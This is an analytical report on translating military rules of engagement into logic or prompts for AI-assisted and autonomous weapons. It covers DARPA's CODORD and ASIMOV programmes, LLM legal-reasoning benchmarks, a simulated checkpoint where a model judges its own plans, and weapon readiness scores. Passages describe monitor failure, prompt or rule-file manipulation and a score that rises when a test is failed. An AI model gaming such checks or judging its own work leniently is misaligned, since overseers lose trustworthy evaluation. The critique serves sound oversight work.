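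An outside team does both the manual and the assisted encoding, which is fairer than letting developers test their own tools. The first targets are modest, since a tool that doubles the work done would pass with 94% correct answers if manual encoding gives 98%. In slides with the same title, Grosof (2024), the programme's manager, called automatic conversion to complex logic exploratory and asked, "is it possible?"

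Oxford (2024), in *Teaching AI to understand ethical rules*, quotes Robert Gerbracht, a US Marine colonel who wants assurance that a machine would pass on his intent "in the spirit in which it was given". CODORD's test questions can measure this only if someone writes questions whose answers differ depending on whether an order is read literally or according to its intent.

RTX (2025) announced a CODORD contract for its BBN Technologies unit, which is building a translator that keeps a person involved. *Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System* (2026) lists ErgoAI, a reasoner with built-in support for exceptions, as one of the programme's target languages. DARPA planned to start the programme in February 2025, which makes the second set of targets due in early 2027, but it does not appear to have published any scores against the first set. The closest public evidence comes from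 studies, partly funded by CODORD, that test models on civil law.

### How accurately models translate rules

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested three methods on 100 invented cases under nine sections of US tax law. In the first, the model calculated the tax itself. In the second, it wrote both the law and the facts as a Prolog program for a solver to run. In the third, it wrote only the facts, and the solver used a version of the law that people had encoded. If a program failed to run, the system gave no answer.

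| Method | GPT-4.1: correct / wrong / no answer | o3: correct / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model calculates the tax | 48 / 52 / 0 | 56 / 44 / 0 |
| Model encodes law and facts | 39 / 31 / 30 | 75 / 15 / 10 |
| Model encodes facts only | 87 / 8 / 5 | 81 / 13 / 6 |

GPT-4.1's score more than doubled when people encoded the law, but it also received five similar cases with correct encodings, so the comparison does not show how much the encoded law helped by itself. The dataset's tax sections had also been edited to remove ambiguity. Someone encoding Article 13 would still have to resolve the ambiguity of "unheeded" and "reasonable time-limit".

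*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) widened the test to 6,232 questions on tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. Models did poorly on the hardest ones. When they encoded both the rules and the facts, the best result on hard tax calculations was 44%, from o3. That set has only 35 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 29% to 60%. On hard housing questions the best score was about 47 out of 100, while guessing yes or no at random would score about 50 if the two answers were equally common. The researchers selected these questions for their difficulty, so the scores understate how models would do on ordinary ones.

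They also classified the errors that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 made on cases where every attempt failed. The table gives the share of each type when the models wrote programs without worked examples.

| Subject | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Wrong arithmetic or threshold | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, amount owed | 35% | 52% | 13% | None |
| Tax, yes or no | 47% | 42% | 12% | None |
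| Baggage fees | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |
| Housing law | 93.5% | None | None | 6.5% |
| Immigration appeals | 77.3% | None | None | 22.7% |

All four types of error could occur with Article 13. A model might get a rule wrong by encoding the general ban on attacking medical units but omitting the article on losing protection. It might get a fact wrong by recording wounded soldiers in a ward as harmful use. It might also add two hours to 10:20 incorrectly, or introduce a bug by misspelling a variable. A wrong rule is harder to notice than a bug, because a bug often stops the program, while a program with a wrong rule usually runs and gives a definite answer.

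Dou and colleagues compared the models' programs with reference programs that may themselves contain errors. A language model wrote most of the reference programs. The researchers kept each one if it ran and gave the right final answer, and people checked only a sample. On a yes-or-no question, a program can misstate the law and still be right by luck. A navy could reduce this problem by testing each encoded rule on many cases with known answers, including pairs that differ in a single fact, such as whether the mortar crew left before or after the deadline.

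Dou and colleagues trained a smaller model on the task. It improved on yes-or-no questions but stayed below 10% on hard tax calculations.

Other researchers have used logics that suit military rules better than plain Prolog. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses a defeasible logic with built-in obligations, prohibitions and permissions. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) reports that recent models can write answer set programs without human help if they correct their own work in a loop. Such a loop can remove errors that stop a program from running, but it would probably not remove the dangerous "not heeded(U)" from the small program for Article 13, because that version runs as well as the safe one.

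### Thirty rules at a simulated checkpoint

Translation is unnecessary if a model can follow the rules as written. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests this at a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones, ground vehicles and robots. The rule file has 30 sentences, of which ten are rules of engagement, ten cover workflow and ten describe what each machine can do. One forbids lethal or violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Another requires at least one machine at every gate at all times.

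When a command arrives, a retrieval program picks the three rules closest to its wording. The language model receives the command, these three rules and the position and status of each machine, and returns a list of machines with an instruction for each. A "JudgeLLM" then approves or rejects the plan. After the machines have moved, it checks their reported positions to see whether the plan worked.

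Solanki and colleagues issued the same ten commands to four small models, which ran on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. The first command was "Hold all positions". Another, "Send all assets to the east gate immediately", conflicts with the rule about covering every gate. The table gives the percentage of missions the judge counted as successful.

| Kind of command | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
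|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine control | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Unknown vehicle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Recovery after an incident | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Several events at once | 100 | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| Conflict with a rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Gemma-2B, the smallest model, was also the fastest, averaging 4.17 seconds per mission. But the percentages are based on few missions. If each model ran each command once, the figures fit only one division of the ten commands: two routine, one unknown vehicle, two recovery, four with several events and one conflict with a rule. This division also reproduces LLaMA's overall score of 80%, and it would mean that the bottom row is based on a single command. Even Gemma's ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of about 26%, if the commands were a random sample of what happens at a checkpoint.

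None of the ten commands calls for lethal force, so the study mostly tests whether the models keep the gates covered. Solanki and colleagues also report no runs without the retrieved rules or without the judge, so it is unclear whether either safeguard improved the results.

Retrieval can also leave out the rule that matters. For an unknown vehicle at the west gate, the program retrieved the inspection workflow, the duty to identify occupants and the rule on restricted zones. It left out the rule that limits machines to observing and reporting when non-combatants are suspected. If the vehicle is a family car, the model has to avoid escalation without the rule that most clearly requires it in its prompt. Thirty one-sentence rules would fit into a single prompt, with some loss of speed, but a full set of national rules and annexes might not.

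A model can instead search a long rulebook itself. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the law in a file and let models look through it with search commands. On hard tax calculations, GPT-5.2's score rose from 30% to 60%, while the smaller Qwen3.5-35B's fell from 34% to 11%. Some of that fall may be due to slowness, since the researchers counted any attempt over ten minutes as wrong. Still, the method may help a large model in a data centre but lower the accuracy of one small enough to run at a checkpoint with no outside connection.

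Public experiments on the law of armed conflict itself appear rare. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is a benchmark that measures how well models that advise on military decisions follow the core legal rules on targeting, and how much civilian harm they tolerate. It makes sense to measure these separately, because a model that targets a hospital with no military use has made a clear legal error, but two models that accept different levels of incidental harm may both be within the law, and a commander would need to know which is stricter.

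### A judge that shares the planner's mistakes

The judge that Solanki and colleagues call independent is the same language model that wrote the plans, with a different prompt, so Gemma judged its own plans. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of its plans. A judge that misses 10% of breaches, regardless of how they arose, would let through a breach in 1% of all plans. If the judge makes the same error that caused most of the breaches, and misses 80% of all breaches as a result, it would let through a breach in 8% of plans.

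The judge also supplied the success rates in the table, so Gemma's 100% means that Gemma approved all ten of its own missions. Under a stricter score, which required missions to follow every rule and include every necessary action, Gemma again scored 100%, while LLaMA fell from 80% to 70%. It is not clear who or what assigned the stricter score.

Another set of figures raises doubts about both. Solanki and colleagues report precision (the share of missions predicted to succeed that really did), recall (the share of real successes that the system predicted) and F1, which combines the two. Every Gemma mission supposedly succeeded, but Gemma's F1 is 0.95, so at least one prediction must have been wrong. Qwen's recall is 0.78, which with ten missions means that nine really succeeded and the system predicted seven of those. Yet the table implies that Qwen succeeded only twice. The researchers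 do not explain how they established the true outcomes or describe any human check of the judge.

They cite earlier work in which strong language models, used as judges, agreed with people more than 80% of the time about the quality of chatbot answers. That work also found that the order and length of the answers could bias a judge. Such agreement is weak evidence that a model would agree with people about whether a plan is lawful.

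Testing a judge properly would not be hard. Military lawyers could write 200 plans, half with a known breach, and count how many breaches the judge approved and how many lawful plans it rejected. Mistaken rejections matter because most real plans should be lawful. If 5% of 1,000 plans contain a breach and the judge is right about 90% of each kind, it rejects 45 plans with a breach and 95 lawful ones. Operators who see that most rejections are mistaken may start to override them.

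### What changes when a rule stays in prose

A model checker cannot verify a rule that exists only as a sentence. Researchers can prove that a controller satisfies G(firing → authorised), but they cannot prove that a language model will always follow "Attempt de-escalation before containment or force", so they can only run the model and count how often it complies. Faults are also harder to locate. When a rule is encoded, an investigator can check separately whether the formula misstates the law and whether the program disobeys the formula. A language model interprets and applies a prose rule in the same calculation, and any explanation it gives may not describe what produced the decision.

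Results can also change with the prompt. Dou and colleagues found that o3's score on hard baggage questions rose from 18.5% to 90.8% when the prompt included worked examples. Adding examples is a bigger change than rewording a sentence, but the result shows how much can depend on text outside the rules. A navy could measure the effect of wording by having officers phrase each command in 20 ways and counting how often the decision changed. An enemy may also supply some of the text, and Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that malicious commands or a corrupted rule file could manipulate their system.

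Rules written in prose can contain unnoticed conflicts. At the checkpoint, one rule requires a machine at every gate at all times. Another forbids moving all the machines unless a confirmed threat requires it, which suggests that a confirmed threat would justify leaving gates without a machine. Both rules have "high" priority. Someone encoding them as defeasible rules would have to decide which prevails, whereas the language model may not always decide the same way.

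In return, rules left in prose cover situations that nobody listed. Faced with the fishing boat that fixed thresholds would flag as hostile, a language model might take into account the nearby harbour, the nets on deck and the time of day, even though no rule mentions them. It might also treat a child seat in a car as a sign of non-combatants. This is an advantage with terms such as "reasonable", because any fixed definition will be wrong in some cases. But the model has to make the decisions that a person encoding the rules would have recorded, such as how much time a warning must allow. It makes them afresh each time, so a lawyer has no fixed answer to review.

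Staff can also change rules written in prose quickly. If a government tightens its rules overnight, an officer can edit a sentence in the checkpoint's file without a logician's help. Someone should still rerun the tests, since a small edit may alter decisions about other rules.

### Letting a model propose and a checker decide

Combining a language model with a logic solver is meant to keep the flexibility of language and the reliability of logic. In the version by Jurayj and colleagues, people encode the law in advance, a model translates each case into facts, and a solver works out the answer. Auditors can inspect the program and know that it produced the result, but the solver does not correct false facts. In GPT-4.1's eight wrong answers, the solver applied a correct encoding of the law to a faulty description of the case.

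Jurayj and colleagues reduced such errors by accepting an answer only if two attempts agreed. When GPT-4.1 calculated the tax directly and also translated the facts for the solver, the two methods agreed on 47 of the 100 cases, and all 47 answers were correct. The other 53 cases got no answer. With so few accepted answers, their true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

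Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a refusal. The researchers counted each refusal as costing $270, the average American's cost of filing a tax return, so the error-free combination cost $143 per case. Running the solver method twice and requiring agreement gave 81 correct answers, 5 wrong ones and 14 refusals, and cost $40 per case. The cheaper design makes sense for tax, but a force deciding whether to attack would consider a wrong "yes" far more serious, and could usually treat a refusal as an order to hold fire.

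In *LOGicalThought*, Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have the language model give the final verdict instead. The model first selects relevant rules, builds a small ontology and writes an ErgoAI program with defeasible rules. The system discards any line that does not compile, runs the rest, and returns the remaining program and its answers to the model. Across contracts, tax law, clinical trials and the rules of Dungeons & Dragons, they report an average improvement of 11.84% in overall performance. The gain over the best alternative was smallest, at no more than 5.5%, for rules with exceptions, which are common in military rules.

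Discarding lines that fail to compile is risky for the same reason. If the exception in the defeasible version of Article 13 is lost, the clinic stays protected, which is cautious, but if the general rule is lost, the program no longer contains the prohibition. A military system should refuse to run an incomplete rule set. Even when every line compiles, the design does not guarantee compliance, because the model gives the final verdict and can override a correct answer from the reasoner.

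The checkpoint would suit a stricter division of labour. Its planner already returns a fixed list of machines and instructions, so a short program could test the most important rule in the experiment:

∀g ∃m assignedTo(m, g)

Every gate must have at least one machine assigned to it. The program would always reject the plan to send everything to the east gate, however the command was worded. Other rules in the file are almost as easy to check, such as the limit of one main task per machine or the ban on using drones for anything except observation. Verified action masking for ships works on the same principle.

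Rules about suspected non-combatants or ambiguous intent would still need judgement. A cautious design would let the language model veto a plan on these grounds but never approve one that the checker had rejected. A misreading by the model could then block a lawful action but could not override an encoded prohibition. The force would also have to decide which people or systems may supply facts to the checker. If the checker relies on the language model's report that sensors have confirmed hostile intent, the rule against lethal force is only as reliable as that report. The confirmation should come from a separate source, such as a named officer or a sensor system with a measured error rate.

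## Human review and readiness scores

Proofs, trials and experiments supply evidence about a weapon, but lawyers and senior officials decide from documents and test results whether that evidence is good enough for a force to use the weapon. DARPA is paying researchers to express part of that judgment as a score.

### Legal review and senior approval

Article 36 of Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States choose their own method and need not publish the result. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy.

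A legal review of a rifle stays valid because the rifle doesn't change, but a software update can change how an autonomous weapon behaves. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that retraining a system should trigger a new review, because the lawyers examined a different version. For example, a drone could pass its review with the safe version of the small program for Article 13, then receive the dangerous "not heeded" version in a later update.

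The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Designs must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego says the directive's procedures ensure that the weapon functions as intended, operates within geographical limits, allows people to terminate its use, and resists an enemy's attempts to manipulate it.

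An autonomous weapon also needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls into an exempt category. Each time, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. One exempt category covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attack.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Blycha and colleagues found no public evidence by November that the Pentagon had issued one. Gallego (2026) had warned that a rapid update could endanger US troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing.

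International talks have so far produced general principles. In 2019 the states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons affirmed that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines, and that these weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. In early March 2026, while governments were meeting at the United Nations in Geneva, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) urged them to strengthen safeguards.

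Neither the 2023 directive nor the 2019 principles requires anyone to write rules in machine-readable form. A force could satisfy both with written orders, trained operators and thorough tests. US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that involve AI. But according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine does not supply them, so anyone encoding the rules still has no official text to translate.

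Reviewers may also have less time. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo that sets a ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, starting when the lawyers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days is very little time to review a program with 30 interacting legal conditions, though it may be enough for a device that fires a net. The memo also stops the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk, so someone has to judge whether a software update counts as one.

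### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited researchers to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous system is to carry it out. DARPA compares its proposed "autonomy readiness levels" to the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s. The programme does not develop weapons or set a formal standard.

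Researchers start from the Pentagon's five principles for AI, under which it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They break each principle into observables, facts that a test can record, such as whether the system consulted a list of protected sites. Many observables concern steps inside the program, so the software needs "test ports" that expose its intermediate results. A maker that refuses to allow this access could not get a full score.

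DARPA planned two phases of 12 months each and set targets for the benchmarks themselves.

| Measure | Meaning | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios that the benchmark can assess accurately | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which the benchmark returns the correct level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far researchers can cut the benchmark's inputs while keeping 90% of its phase 1 coverage | None | Not yet set |

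The first two targets can be measured only if somebody knows the correct level. In DARPA's example, repeatability is 60% if 30 of 50 similar scenarios give the same score. By this measure, a benchmark that gave every weapon level 5 would be 100% repeatable. A government team checks the benchmarks, and a separate group advises on ethics and law, but their judgement of the correct level would need testing too.

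DARPA also wants to measure a weapon's reasoning about an attack separately from its object recognition, which helps engineers find the cause of a failure. But a drone with a high ethical score could still misidentify the hospital ship Alba, so a commander would also need a perception score.

DARPA (2024) named seven contractors that December: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. According to Space Daily, CoVar represents scenarios and the commander's intent as graphs and uses the graphs to rate ethical difficulty. Saab, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a language model to help generate scenarios, then changes them step by step to find where a system's behavior changes. According to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring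 ethical readiness*, the University of New South Wales works with Arizona State University on a project called "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". Researchers linked to Lockheed Martin and Kitware have published more detailed methods.

### The ethics knowledge graph

Arkin and colleagues, two of whom work at Lockheed Martin, describe their method in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It builds on the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim. Engineers cannot prove directly that a weapon "acts ethically", so they divide the claim into smaller ones until they reach claims that a test can settle. Arkin and colleagues store the result as an "ethics knowledge graph". One branch might run as follows, with the last three steps invented for illustration:

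1. The drone acts ethically.
2. It follows the "responsible" principle.
3. It takes due care when civilians are near a target.
4. It compares the available aiming points and chooses the least harmful.
5. Observable: the expected civilian deaths for the chosen aiming point and for each one it rejected.

A reviewer who doubts the top claim can follow it down to the evidence. But the lower claims prove the upper one only if the graph omits nothing important. If no branch covers surrender, every claim in the graph could have good evidence even if the drone shoots surrendering soldiers.

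The score is based on three assessments. Before any simulation, testers rate the ethical difficulty of the mission and the ethical capability of the weapon, judging capability from records such as the weapon's design and test history. They then simulate many variants of the mission and score the weapon's "ethical activity", meaning what it actually does. The test ports provide data on how the weapon senses targets, reasons about their surroundings and decides whether to attack.

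The weapon receives a separate readiness level for each of the five principles. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal. One means minimal legal compliance, as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers stand for percentage improvements on that minimum. Optional letters record ethical abilities beyond the law:

- A, for double intention: deliberately reducing harm to civilians, even at some cost to the mission or the force.
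- B, for honour: avoiding conduct that is lawful but dishonourable.
- C, for "jus ad bellum assurance".
- D, for reasoning about context in ways that help people with difficult choices.

Jus ad bellum is the law on when a state may go to war, and a drone can hardly ensure compliance with it. The wording of C is probably a slip. Where C has jus ad bellum, Arkin and colleagues' own list of ethical concerns has jus post bellum, by which they mean effects on the population after the war.

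### An illustrative score

Arkin and colleagues give no formula for combining the three assessments and no worked score, so every number in this example is invented. The example uses the mission from the 2009 ethical governor, in which an enemy convoy is between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi.

1. Testers rate the difficulty at 0.8 out of 1 because civilians are close on three sides.
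2. They rate the drone's capability at 0.9. It can estimate civilian harm, but its test records include few night flights.
3. A military lawyer decides that the law would allow an average of at most 2.0 expected civilian deaths per attack in these scenarios.
4. In 1,000 simulated attacks the drone averages 1.3, which is 35% below the limit.
5. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 35% = 25.2%.
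6. Each full 10% adds one level to the minimum of 1, so the drone reaches level 3.
7. It earns an A because it kept looking for a safer aiming point after finding a lawful one.

The drone's score for the "responsible" principle is therefore 3A. This score depends almost as much on the formula as on the drone's conduct. If the testers reported difficulty separately instead of multiplying by it, the result would be 31.5%, and the drone would reach level 4.

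### What the score can hide

The lawyer's limit has an even larger effect. If a second lawyer set it at 1.5 deaths, the same drone would be only 13% better than the minimum and would stay at level 1 after the multiplication. If a third lawyer set it at 1.2, the drone's conduct would be illegal and its score would be 0. Reasonable commanders disagree about proportionality, so lawyers probably would too, but Arkin and colleagues report no test of whether they do. Researchers could ask ten military lawyers to set limits independently for the same 50 scenarios, then publish the resulting range of readiness levels.

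"Improvement over the legal minimum" also makes more sense for some rules than for others. An attacker can cause 35% less civilian harm than the law allows, but cannot comply 35% more fully with the ban on deliberately attacking civilians. A minimum for "traceable" is even harder to find, because the law of armed conflict sets no general standard for how openly developers document their methods. The score also needs to be paired with a measure of completed lawful missions, because a drone that never fires could otherwise score well.

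The letters can have a similar problem. A drone might earn an A merely for taking the precautions that Protocol I already requires.

The most serious weakness is the use of averages, because the law applies to each attack. Suppose that in 990 of the 1,000 runs the drone causes one expected death, and in the other ten it bombs the hospital and kills 31 patients. The average is still 1.3, and the drone still gets 3A. A commander could not tell from that figure that the drone had bombed the hospital in ten runs.

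Arkin and colleagues could reply that illegal use earns a zero, but they do not explain whether one unlawful run among thousands makes the whole score zero. If it does, the score depends on the number of runs. A drone that commits a breach in an average of one in 1,000 runs would have about a 90% chance of passing 100 runs and almost no chance of passing 10,000, so its maker would have a reason to test less. It would be better to fix the number of runs in advance and report grave breaches separately, along with the highest breach rate that is plausible given the results.

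Adding weighted scores can also hide a breach. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes that an autonomous weapon use simulated scenarios to derive its weights for proportionality and for protecting its own side's forces. If a designer then adds the two weighted scores, a large gain in force protection can offset excessive harm to civilians, even though the law prohibits such harm regardless of the gain.

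### A drone that ignored bystanders

ASIMOV's contractors have published few results, and the programme's own page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, lists none. The most detailed public test is in *REBAR*, by Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Kitware. The paper credits DARPA funding without naming the programme, but it uses the same principles, readiness levels and test ports as ASIMOV.

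Diller and colleagues tested a simulated quadcopter that searches for military equipment and reports it. They broke the five principles into 43 attributes and 135 observables, then generated 215 versions of the mission that varied the drone's approach, the concealment of targets, and the number and closeness of civilians. The drone classified soldiers, civilians and vehicles well and usually completed its mission. It did badly at refraining from marking targets near bystanders, even in easy scenarios. They concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

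This is a useful finding, and they could see it only because they reported the attributes separately. But the failure is unsurprising, because their conditions for engaging a target concern the confidence and consistency of the identification, and none concerns bystanders. Adding a rule about bystanders to the same drone and checking whether the score improves would be a stronger test.

Under the scoring rule, a drone can raise its score for an attribute by failing an easy observable. Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100. If the drone succeeds, it receives that difficulty as its score, give or take a few points of partial credit. If it fails, the observable drops out of the score and lowers a separate "confidence" figure. The attribute's score is the lowest among the successes. In the paper's example, the observables have difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, so a drone that fails only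 the first scores about 50, while one that succeeds at all three scores about 30.

| Result | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all three | 30 | 100% |
| Fails the easiest, passes the other two | 50 | 67% |

Failing the easiest test raises the score by 20 points. Diller and colleagues defend the rule because it tracks successes and failures independently, and a reader who sees both figures will notice the failure. A reader who saw only the score would rank the worse drone higher. Confidence can also mislead, because a drone that failed only the observable about bystanders would have a confidence of 99.3% if all 135 observables counted equally.

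"Ethical difficulty" in this system can also refer to physical conditions rather than a hard moral choice. For recognising vehicles, it depends on the time of day, rain, fog and altitude. A convoy beside a hospital at noon in clear weather would be easy on that scale, though a lawyer might find the case very hard. Users can change the factors, but Diller and colleagues acknowledge that building these breakdowns is laborious and requires people who understand both robots and the subject. They add that simulation cannot measure some things, such as whether a physical kill switch works.

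### The designers' replies

DARPA's managers concede much of this. T. J. Klausutis, who ran the programme in 2024, said "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible" and that quantifying ethics is harder than ethics itself. He hoped the programme would at least help researchers agree on benchmarks and decide what to ask next. His caution answers the criticism that the programme is overconfident, but it doesn't give commanders a reason to rely on a score yet.

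A better defence is that the alternative is vaguer. Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the University of New South Wales team, told ASU News that international debate had stayed "at a level of generality" and that his project would evaluate particular systems. Lawyers already make contestable judgements when they review a weapon. A graph records those judgements where others can challenge them, as a note beside the two-hour time limit for Article 13 would. The three imaginary lawyers would disagree without a score too, but their disagreement would be harder to see.

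DARPA asked for a separate level for each principle, not a single overall number, and suggested that testers might one day count ethical false positives and false negatives, as they do for classifiers. If "false positive" means an unlawful attack, the count would include the ten hospital bombings. Officials could still reduce the five levels and the table of errors to one figure on a slide. A rule that every summary must report grave breaches would help.

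### Rules that an officer signs

Scores describe how a weapon behaves in tests, while Blycha and colleagues propose a way to control which rules it uses in an operation. A planner would write the mission in the usual format for an operations order and pair the relevant paragraphs with "programmable clauses". Each clause would state a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. A legal officer would review the rules, and the commander's ordinary approval would then act as a digital signature that puts the clauses into force and identifies the officer responsible.

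Software called a "legal interlock" would check each proposed act against the signed clauses and allow it, deny it or refer it to a named commander. In the paper's fictional exercise, a rescue drone flies in mountains where it often loses contact. Four clauses run on a chip inside the drone, which blocks any manoeuvre that they don't allow, and two more run at headquarters when the link returns. The drone's authority lapses at limits set in the plan, even if nobody can reach it. For some kinds of attack, several officers' separate interlocks would have to agree, so that one compromised component could not authorise force on its own.

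Under the proposal, investigators could establish who approved a rule and which version was running. The system would also check periodically whether the software still matched what the lawyers had reviewed, which would catch the update to the Article 13 program. If the software no longer matched, the system could narrow or withdraw the drone's authority.

A signature does much less for faithfulness. It proves that an officer approved a paragraph and a formula together, but the two may still differ in meaning. An officer who cannot read logic could sign the "not heeded" version in good faith. Signed data also cannot guarantee correct perception. The interlock can refuse an altered sensor record, but a classifier can still mislabel an authentic image.

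Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list empirical validation among their open questions. Their proposal is a design, and there is no public evidence yet about how well officers would review such clauses or how often the interlock would block a lawful act.

### No known certification of a fielded system

No armed force is publicly known to have certified a fielded system against an ontology of doctrine or ethics. This is only weak evidence that none has, because states rarely publish weapon reviews and classified programmes may have done it. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If that is accurate, the Pentagon has had little reason to certify a weapon that does so.

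The Pentagon's newest programme for autonomous weapons relies instead on evidence from competitions, exercises and combat. Its leaders wrote in October 2026 that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that these three tests would determine which ones to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Exercises can reveal faults that simulations miss. Combat is a poor test of whether a weapon attacks hospitals, because a legal review is meant to establish that before the weapon is used.

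Real projects have struggled to follow much simpler guidance. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which were still at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow six tenets for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). By February 2026, the division that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten authorized posts.
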